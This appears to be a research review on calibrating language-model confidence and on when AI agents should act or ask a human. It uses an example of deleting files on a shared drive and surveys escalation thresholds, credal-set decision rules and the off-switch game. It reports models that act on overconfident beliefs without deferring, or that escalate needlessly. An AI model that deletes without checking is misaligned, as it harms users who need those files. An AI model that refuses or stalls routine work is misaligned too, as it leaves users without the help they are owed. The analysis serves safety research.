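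Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that a model sometimes produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 less than 5% of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong. A calibration reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by shifting stated confidence among a few high values, but it didn't improve AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. DCPO did improve AUROC, so training can sometimes overcome this limit.

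Huang and colleagues cap m, so that DPO stops pushing replies apart, and lower the cap when the original model was unsure. After eight passes over the preference data, this left 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. After one pass it left only 2.4% fewer, and ECE was 0.279, compared with 0.282 for ordinary DPO. The cap mostly prevents damage from prolonged training and does little for overconfidence that is already there.

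### What a repair for goals could be fitted to

All the successful repairs used questions with known answers, except the cap on DPO, which uses preferences between replies. For goals, the nearest substitute for a known answer is a record of what people chose. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, used such records from a Luxembourgish news site, where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. Two small models predicted a reader's next reaction from their earlier ones. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 54% of the time, with an ECE of 0.20. Predictions based on each reader's past share of likes alone were right 59% of the time, with an ECE of 0.06.

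After fine-tuning on about 57,000 recorded reactions, the model was right 76% of the time and its ECE was 0.006. The test readers were not in the training data, so what the model learned carried over to new people. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can repair calibration on human preferences. But a like is a binary choice that the site always records. The woman with the drive leaves no such record unless the assistant asks her or she complains.

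Complaints are less reliable than answers from users, because some harmed users don't complain. Suppose deletion harms 10% of users and the developer counts every deletion without a complaint as a success. If fewer than three in four of the harmed users complain, the recorded harm rate is below 7.5%, and an assistant recalibrated on these records will keep deleting. Answers to the assistant's own questions are also a biased sample, because it asks mostly when it is unsure. A developer could avoid both problems by having the assistant ask a random sample of users even when it would otherwise act. With about 580 truthful answers from similar cases, a harm rate of 10% would be two standard errors above 7.5%.

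Without such data, a developer would have to hope that calibration on facts carries over to goals. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains, and its tests left out subjective advice. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a judgment about a person, working out an author's age from their writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either misleading or no use in telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can't help there, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found better results for agents deciding whether to seek clarification. Their confidence was too high throughout, which rescaling can fix because the confidence was still useful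 for ranking cases.

It isn't clear that using the base model instead would be better, even where a developer has access to it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 decisions that people made in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, the base models predicted people's choices better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained models did. The post-trained models did better in one-shot games, in choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do and away from how they respond to each other over time. They measured how well the models predicted choices, not how well calibrated they were about goals. If goals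 follow the same pattern, a post-trained model may better predict what a stranger wants from a first request, and a base model may better predict what someone wants after months of working with the assistant.

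## How models choose when they can act or ask

Recalibrating a language model's probabilities helps the drive assistant only if those probabilities determine what it does. Some assistants have a program that multiplies probabilities by payoffs and picks the better option. In many others, the language model that reads the request also chooses whether to delete the files or ask about them. Researchers have tested such choices on recorded human decisions, simulated users with hidden preferences, and medical diagnoses. The recorded decisions and hidden preferences are closer to human goals than exam questions are, but none of the tests involved a real person waiting for help.

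### The threshold for acting

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study a model that predicts what a person would decide and then either acts on its prediction or escalates, which is their word for deferring. Escalating has a fixed cost, the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and has a larger fixed cost if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, acting costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. That is less than the cost of escalating when

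p > 1 − (cost of escalating) / (cost of an error)

With the drive example's numbers, this gives 1 − 3/40 = 0.925, which is equivalent to the threshold of 0.075 for the harmful goal. The gain of 10 from freeing space doesn't affect the threshold because she gets it whether the assistant deletes at once or asks first.

Suppose the model overestimates its true chance p of being right by a fixed amount μ. It acts when p + μ is above the threshold, so it behaves as if the threshold were lower by μ. A bias of 0.03 lowers the drive assistant's effective threshold from 0.925 to 0.895, so when the true chance is 0.9, it deletes when it should ask. An underconfident model has a negative μ and asks too often.

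DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. It rises slowly at first, because a small bias changes the choice only in cases near the threshold, where acting and asking are worth almost the same. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, doubling the bias quadruples the extra loss.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally bad. With more than two goals, some errors may be worse than others, so the prevented loss is a better guide than the chance of being right.

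The formula also assumes that the human is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for a model that can hand its task to a stronger model, which is right with probability q. If finishing the task itself takes no further computing, the first model should keep the task when its chance of success is above q − (loss from handing over)/(loss from an error). With q = 0.95 and the drive's figures, that is 0.875. The threshold calculated earlier for a woman who errs 5% of the time was higher, at about 0.91, because a wrongly refused deletion loses her only 10, while Shaikh's formula uses a loss of 40 for any wrong outcome.

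### Eight models and recorded human decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took their main tasks from records of what people did. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films somebody rated higher. Only the film task concerns what a person likes, and none concerns what a user meant by a request.

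Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case along with a sentence about the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The standard prompt said nothing about costs. From cases with different stated accuracies, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time:

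| Family | Model and threshold | Model and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B, 56% | Qwen3.5-397B, 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano, 91% | GPT-5-mini, 53% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B, above 100% | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were never wrong. All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed greatly, and model size didn't predict the differences.

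No threshold in the table is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't say how bad each outcome would be. But a developer who lets one of these models manage the shared drive also gets its threshold. If the thresholds carried over, GPT-5-mini would delete files about half the time when there was a 47% chance that somebody needed them, and Llama 3.3 70B would usually ask even when there was no risk.

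DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the sentence about the rule's accuracy and measuring how often the model escalated without it. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the sentence, and had also escalated 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, where a condition is a group of similar cases. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80% for every model.

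Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were instead underconfident in most conditions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments, so no single correction would fix both.

However, the models were not asked how confident they were, and the method assumes that a model acts on its own confidence as it would on a stated accuracy. Telling a model that a rule is right 80% of the time also reminds it that errors are possible. Without that reminder, the model might escalate less even at the same level of confidence, and some of the measured overconfidence would then come from the method.

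A developer can't infer a model's caution from its confidence, or the reverse. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and also one of the highest thresholds, while GPT-5-mini was often underconfident and had the lowest threshold. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak link between the two.

The subject of a question can also affect whether a model acts or asks, independently of the model's chance of being right. On a fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the stated accuracy made little difference. This behavior may be sensible for moral dilemmas.

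### Stating the costs and training the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice that this threshold requires:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
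| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

When the prompt gave no costs, the models were scored against a cost ratio they had never seen, so those low scores are weak evidence about their judgment. When the prompt did state the costs, Qwen3.5-9B hardly used them unless it could also reason. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and its score didn't improve.

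Fine-tuning on worked calculations did much better. Each training answer subtracted the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. For the drive, the accuracy is 90% and the cost ratio is 40/3, so the result is 40/3 × 0.1 ≈ 1.33. This is more than 1, so the model should escalate. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data, and when the prompt stated the costs in different words.

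When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence about accuracy, the trained model's score fell from 100% to about 84% on the two tasks they tested. The model kept doing the same arithmetic, but with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model did. The test used cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at most of them any accuracy between 75% and 85% leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 2 the threshold is 50%, so the model should act, and at 8 or more the threshold is at least 87.5%, so it should escalate. The exact accuracy matters at a ratio of 4, where the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught the model how to use a probability in the decision, but not how to estimate that probability.

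### How much a better belief adds

REVOIR, which uses a language model's guesses about the user's intent to compare the value of asking with that of acting, had to supply its own probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on a simulated household task in which an assistant prepares breakfast for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. "Familiar" people are those whose preference profiles were available as examples or training data:

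| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned clarification policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asking | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

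For familiar people, REVOIR's prompt already contained the profile it was supposed to infer, so the results for new people are a better test. With new people, REVOIR still beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that asked 22 questions, so asking more questions was not enough to do well.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, where satisfying every preference is worth 1, yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions. For new people, an assistant that already knew their preferences satisfied about 9 points more than REVOIR did, so a few more questions might have been worthwhile. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue questions that help only in combination.

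These results come from the version of REVOIR that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version keeps six complete profiles and scores each one as a whole. Without examples, it satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than the ordinary reasoning agent, although it compared asking with acting in the same way and asked a similar number of questions. Comparing the values of asking and acting didn't help when the belief was poor. Switching to separate probabilities raised the share of preferences satisfied by about 15 percentage points, and giving the whole-profile version example profiles raised it by nearly as much.

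More accurate probabilities may not account for all of that gain. Keeping a separate probability for each preference also lets the assistant ask about one uncertain preference at a time, and it changes how the assistant scores its plans.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a different decision rule for answering ambiguous questions, keeping the form of the belief the same. Under this rule, the model asks clarifying questions until its probabilities are concentrated enough on one reading, instead of comparing values as REVOIR does. With a small Llama model, the rule scored 0.522 for correctness after 3.9 questions, while REVOIR scored 0.537 after 1.9 questions and 0.544 after 4.0. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model shown the right answer scored 0.619.

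The rule affected users' effort more when they could correct a wrong answer. In that setting, the alternative rule led to 11.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 2.2 for REVOIR at its tightest word budget, and to slightly worse answers. When users couldn't correct answers, though, an ordinary reasoning agent did about as well as REVOIR with this small model, scoring 0.541 after 3.8 questions.

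Ordinary agents built on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once their reasoning effort was set above "low", and their answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that such models use their extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they need to know more. Qwen3.5-9B escalated less when it reasoned without stated costs, which fits this explanation. A model that has become more accurate can be right to act more often, but the agents that seldom asked gave worse answers than REVOIR.

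Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered at once with some reasoning than with any of the methods that could ask questions, because it tended to cover several readings of the question in one long answer. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. An assistant can't cover several readings this way when the task is to delete something.

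A language model played the users in both tasks. In a check of the question-answering task, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. REVOIR still had an advantage when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions.

### Whether stated probabilities govern the choice

The probability a model states when asked may have nothing to do with the choice it makes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on four medical diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation with the same evidence, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

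One test was whether the stated probability contained everything about the patient that had influenced the choice. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability of illness to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 50 patients as ill, of whom 22 are ill, and rules out illness in the other 50, of whom 8 are ill. Illness is more common in the first group, so the choices must reflect information that the 30% probability left out. This test needs no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

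All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but the failures were often small. Using the model's choice along with its stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures. This is expected, because recalibration changes every 30% to the same new number, such as 25%, so it can't separate two patients who both received 30%.

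They also checked whether the choices moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, were compatible with a weaker version of the rule in six, and went the wrong way in one. So the probabilities were related to the choices, but didn't capture everything the models used to make them.

Noise may explain part of the failure. If a model's stated probability varies from one conversation to the next, its choice is a second noisy measurement of the same belief, so it adds information even when the model isn't leaving anything out.

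A study from September 2026 allows for such noise. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about every case and inferred a single degree of belief, z, from all the answers. The cases concerned testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted the equation

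log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

with b above zero. The model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equals −a/b, which gives its threshold for that decision.

For the most capable models, z predicted answers that had not been used to infer it. The predictions usually ranked pairs of cases in the right order, scoring about 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. A single stated probability had over 90% of that predictive power in the best models and noticeably less in weak ones.

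Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. A prompt could tell the model to act if the probability is above 10%, that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins 9 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. All three imply a threshold of 10%. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, which ranged from 5% to 33%. The weaker models deviated further from them, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet.

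This is encouraging for the drive assistant, whose threshold of 7.5% for the harmful goal lies within that range. But the decisions Smolin and Wilder studied did not include the option to ask someone. Their results also show that stated probabilities predict choices, but not that they control them. Both could come from the same reading of the evidence, in which case changing the number afterwards would not affect the choice.

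A model's belief can also depend on the reasoning it happens to produce. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Stated probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A developer who wants to know what an assistant believes when it deletes files should therefore ask for its probability right after the reasoning that led to the deletion, not in a fresh conversation.

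### When correcting the probability corrects the decision

If a program computes the choice, a corrected probability changes the decision directly. For example, if the model gives the harmful goal a probability of 0.05 and recalibration corrects it to the true 0.1, the program asks instead of deleting the files. The payoffs must also be right. A program may get these from a language model too, as REVOIR does. If the model rates the harm at 20 instead of 40, asking prevents an expected loss of only 2 even with the corrected probability, so the program deletes the files.

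When the model chooses for itself, the same mistake can have different causes. The model might delete because it believes the harmful goal has probability 0.05, or because it has the right probability but treats a question as a loss of 5 to the woman instead of 3. Correcting the probability helps only in the first case, and an observer can't tell from the deletion alone which case it is.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, try to separate these causes by working out how bad each outcome would have to be to explain a model's choices, given its stated probabilities. Suppose a model rules out an illness when its stated probability is below 10%, diagnoses it above 60% and defers in between. The 10% threshold implies that deferring is as bad as a 10% risk of missing the illness, so it is a tenth as bad as a missed illness. The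 60% threshold implies that deferring is as bad as a 40% risk of a false alarm, so it is four tenths as bad as a false alarm. The model therefore acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

All the models that Yamin and colleagues tested had trouble describing the costs that best explained their own choices, and trouble adopting costs given in a prompt. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's own account of the cost it assigns to asking a question. The researchers also included a check for whether supplying the correct probability changes the costs that a model seems to use. If it does, supplying a better probability can have an unintended effect.

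Correcting only the probability can even make the choices worse. Suppose a model's own threshold for acting is 0.97 and it overestimates its chance of being right by 0.05. It then acts when the true chance is above 0.92, which is almost the right threshold for the shared drive because the two errors nearly cancel. If only the overconfidence were corrected, the model would ask even when there was a 96% chance that the woman wanted space. She would then lose 3 by being asked, to prevent an expected loss of 1.6.

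The prompts in *Act or Escalate?* stated the accuracy, so the experiments give some idea of how much a correct probability helps a model that chooses for itself. Even with the costs stated and more reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B chose wrongly 21% of the time and GPT-5-mini 13%. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds suggest that newer models may do better. Training on worked calculations removed nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's errors, but the trained model was only multiplying an error rate by a cost ratio and comparing the result with 1, which an ordinary program can do without training.

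## Combined errors and decision rules that tolerate them

A program that computes the choice between acting and asking uses whatever probability it receives, and several errors may have shaped that number. In the drive example, the true probability that the woman wants only duplicates removed is 0.1. Suppose a developer splits one of the goals into three before normalising, and overconfidence then multiplies the log-odds by 1.5. The result depends on which goal the developer split:

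| List of goals | Harmful goal after normalising | After sharpening | Prevented loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.1 | 0.036 | 1.4 | Delete |
| Harmless goal split | 0.0625 | 0.017 | 0.7 | Delete |
| Harmful goal split | 0.167 | 0.082 | 3.3 | Ask |

In the second row, both errors bias the decision towards deleting. Splitting alone lowers the log-odds of the harmful goal by 0.51, and sharpening alone lowers them by 1.10. Together they lower them by 1.86, which is more than the sum, because sharpening also multiplies the error from splitting.

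In the third row, the errors nearly cancel, and the assistant narrowly makes the right choice. If rewording adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, about 42% of wordings lead it to delete. If a developer merged the split harmful goals again without correcting the overconfidence, the probability would fall to 0.036 and the assistant would delete.

The cancellation also depends on the order of the errors, and the table assumes that sharpening comes after normalising. If the program asks about each goal separately, each answer is probably overconfident before the program normalises it. The probability of each of the three harmful goals then falls from 0.06 to 0.016, their normalised total is 0.047, and the assistant deletes the files.

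Most of the flaws can push in either direction:

| Flaw | Pushes towards deleting when | Pushes towards asking when |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised weights, with a fixed penalty for asking | they sum to less than one | they sum to more than one |
| Splitting goals before normalising | the split goals are harmless | the split goals are harmful |
| Separate answers pulled towards one half, then normalised | the list is long (over ten goals here) | the list is short |
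| Goals missing from the list | deleting would do harm under them | deleting would serve them |
| A direct answer that differs from its breakdown | it overstates the chance that deleting will please her | it understates that chance |
| A fresh posterior for each imagined reply | the harmful goal's average probability rises | its average probability falls |
| A preference for one position in the list | a harmless goal is in that position | a harmful goal is in that position |
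| Random variation between wordings | asking is right by a small margin | deleting is right by a small margin |
| Picking the highest of many noisy estimates | most of the estimates are for plans | most of the estimates are for questions |
| Overconfidence | the harmful goal's true probability is below one half | never (above one half, it favours leaving the files alone) |
| Rounding small probabilities | they round down to zero | they round up |

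These errors are unlikely to balance out. The harmful goal is usually the less likely one, so overconfidence will usually favour deleting, and the goals nobody thought to list are often ones the plan would damage. A developer could try to measure and correct every flaw, or choose a decision rule that doesn't need one exact probability.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

An assistant can keep a set of probabilities, which philosophers call a *credal set*, instead of a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a complete and coherent opinion. Every member updates by Bayes' rule when the committee learns something new.

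A set of probabilities can distinguish cases that a single probability cannot. A probability of 0.1 might come from a thousand similar requests, or it might be the average of three answers of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.26. People often treat such cases differently, as an example from Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests they think blue more likely. No single probability of drawing blue is consistent with both choices, but a set of probabilities can be.

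With a set of probabilities, each option has a range of expected values. Suppose the probability q of the harmful goal is between 0.04 and 0.2. Deleting is worth 10 − 50q, which ranges from 0 to 8, and asking is worth 7 − 10q, which ranges from 5 to 6.6. Neither option is better for every q in the range, so the assistant needs a further rule to choose between them. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules.

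One rule is to choose the option with the best *worst-case expected value*. For each option, the assistant finds the lowest expected value under any probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses this rule to choose between courses of treatment and places it in the tradition of Abraham Wald and of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

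Another rule is *minimax regret*, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces to Leonard Savage. For each probability in the set, an option's regret is the gap between its expected value and the best option's. The assistant picks the option whose largest regret across the set is smallest.

| Range for the harmful goal | Worst value, deleting | Worst value, asking | Largest regret, deleting | Largest regret, asking |
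|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 7 | 6.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0 to 1 | −40 | −3 | 40 | 3 |

Under both rules the assistant asks in the first row and deletes in the second, so a cautious rule doesn't always lead to asking. In the third row the two rules give different results. The worst case for both options is at the top of the range, so the worst-case rule favours asking whenever the top is above 0.075 and no higher than 0.7, wherever the bottom is. Minimax regret compares the mistakes at the two ends of the range, and here it favours asking when the midpoint is above 0.075.

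In the last row, the assistant knows nothing about what the woman wants. Doing nothing is always worth 0, which beats the −3 for asking, so under the worst-case rule the assistant leaves the drive alone and doesn't ask her. Doing nothing has a regret of up to 10, so under minimax regret the assistant asks. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which concerns climate economics, also describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

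The worst-case rule has trouble with situations in which every option turns out equally badly. Suppose the disk might be about to fail, which would mean a loss of 50 for the woman whatever the assistant does. That loss could be the worst case for every option, and the rule then couldn't distinguish between them. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes this point about agents that train with unknown partners. Under minimax regret, such a situation doesn't affect the choice, because every option has zero regret in it.

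An option's regret depends on what else is available, so adding a third plan can change which of the first two the assistant prefers. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* gives this as a reason for not using regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer some evidence that minimising regret helps when the important cases are rare. They trained agents in mazes where cheese was usually in one corner. An agent that maximises average value can learn to head for the corner and ignore the cheese, because this rarely loses anything. In regret-based training, an adversary searches for mazes where the agent does much worse than it could. This made the mistake less common but didn't always prevent it. The method needs a reliable reward in those rare mazes. For the shared drive, somebody would have to anticipate a woman who wants only duplicates removed, and know how bad the deletion is for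 her.

### Where the range could come from

A developer could get a range of probabilities by asking for the probability in several wordings and orders, both directly and through a breakdown by goal, and keeping the answers separate. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, do something similar with several fine-tuned versions of one model. They point out that averaging would lose information, because five versions that each favour a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability across those answers.

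The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. On factual multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time, and when it did, it was right 89% to 98% of the time. Corrupting the accompanying text made it commit less often, as it should.

The basic rule depends only on which answer is more likely, so it would be unsafe for the shared drive. If the probability of the harmful goal is between 0.04 and 0.2, the probability of "she wants space" is at least 0.8, and the system would commit to that answer. Manchingal and colleagues treat decisions where some mistakes are worse than others separately. An assistant would have to apply its rule to the values of deleting and asking.

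The assistant should also calculate those values within each answer before taking a range. Suppose one wording gives two harmful goals probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.06. The total is 0.07 under both wordings, so the prevented loss is 2.8 and the assistant should delete. If it instead added the highest figure for each goal, it would get 0.12, a total that neither wording gives, and it would ask.

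A range from the lowest answer to the highest can only widen as more answers come in. Averaging gets more accurate with more wordings, but the worst-case rule just gets more cautious. The next table shows how often the assistant asks under that rule if the wording noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds and no error is common to all the wordings:

| Wordings | True probability 0.1 (asking is right) | True probability 0.05 (deleting is right) |
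|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 19% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 58% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 97% |

Four wordings almost eliminate the wrong deletion, whereas averaging them would still leave it at 10%. But with sixteen wordings, the assistant asks nearly everyone, including people whose files are at little risk. A better design might first average over rewordings to remove noise, then take the range across methods that consistently disagree, such as the direct answer and the breakdown. The width of that range would then reflect conflicting judgments, not just the number of prompts.

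A range of this kind cannot reveal an error that every answer shares. If overconfidence moves the true value of 0.1 to 0.036 and the answers to different wordings scatter around 0.036, the range might be 0.02 to 0.06, which is narrow but excludes the true value. This is the second row of the earlier table, where both rules favour deleting.

Such agreement is common on factual questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 people collected from the GPT-4.1 family using their own prompts, with 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them, though usually only two or three people had tried each one.

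Asking different models is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so a set of every answer the models gave would usually have kept the correct answer when the vote discarded it. But fifteen random guesses would often include the correct answer too, and a set that wide rarely settles a decision.

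Even the format of the question can produce agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced much of the pattern in models' shared errors to a preference for certain answer letters. Changing the order of the goals would expose that kind of shared error, but not overconfidence. To allow for overconfidence, a developer could add a corrected answer to the set. Dividing the log-odds of 0.06 by 1.5 gives a probability of 0.138, and both rules favour asking when the range is 0.02 to 0.138. The developer needs only a rough estimate of how overconfident the model is.

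### When the woman cannot rank the options herself

A set can also be the right description when the woman herself is uncertain. She may want both more space and a complete record of old projects, and have no view on how much of one she would trade for the other. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would choose the clean-up if it were made slightly better, while someone who can't compare the options may still be unable to choose.

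*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* extends the off-switch game to such a person. The human first sends the robot a message containing choices she has made, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot learns her preferences from the message, then carries out a new plan, keeps the status quo or defers to her. If it defers, she compares the two options with some random error.

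Let d be the new plan's expected advantage over the status quo, s the standard deviation of the robot's belief about that advantage, and σ the standard deviation of her error about each option. The value of deferring, relative to the status quo, is

d × Φ(d/τ) + (s²/τ) × φ(d/τ), where τ² = s² + 2σ²

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If the robot has no uncertainty, s is zero and the second term disappears. The first term alone is always less than the better of d and 0 when she makes errors, so deferring is never best. With the drive's mean and standard deviation, and no errors, deferring beats acting by 3.8, as in the original game. If her errors give the comparison a standard deviation of 20, the advantage falls to 1.4, which would not justify a penalty of 3 for asking.

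In one version of the game, the human can't tell apart two options whose values differ by less than a fixed amount. If the robot defers to her in such a case, she selects both, and the payoff is a pair of values, each slightly reduced as a penalty for indecision. The robot can judge the pair by its lower value or its higher one, and this choice affects how often it defers. Judging by the lower value is close to the worst-case rule.

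In another version, the human has several separate aims, and the robot can rule out an option only if another dominates it. If the robot is uncertain and the human makes no errors, deferring is never ruled out, but acting may not be either. When both options remain, the robot needs another rule to choose between them. Deferring would be a natural choice, though it may achieve little if the human is undecided too.

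All of this assumes that the robot's belief comes from correct Bayesian updating, that the human and the robot both know the prior and the size of her errors, and that she reports her choices honestly. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while three ways of approximating the full posterior led to similar decisions. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't use models that give no measure of uncertainty. That seems right, but uncertainty isn't enough, because an assistant that gives the harmful goal a probability of 0.017 is uncertain and still deletes the files. The simulations drew the human's preferences from the kind of prior that the robot assumed, so they can't show what happens when a language model supplies a bad one. A commonly known prior is unlikely in real applications, according to the paper.

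### Requiring approval whatever the probabilities are

A simpler safeguard is to require a human's approval for certain actions, however confident the assistant is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an assistant escalates if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if it would go over budget. Any one of these is enough, so the assistant escalates before an irreversible deletion even if the deletion is very likely to succeed. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, asks the user before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

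A fixed requirement to ask doesn't use the posterior, so none of the flaws in the table of directions can affect it. The case for it gets stronger as the possible damage grows. Raising the damage from 40 to 4,000 lowers the threshold for asking from 7.5% to 0.075%. A language model might tell 5% from 10%, but it probably can't be relied on to tell 0.05% from 0.1%, and it may round both to zero. For such actions, the requirement loses at most 3 each time and replaces a calculation that was probably never reliable.

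One objection to this rule is that it makes the assistant less useful. If the damage is 40 and only 1% of people would suffer it, each needless question leaves the woman worse off by 2.6 on average. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends checkpoints based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

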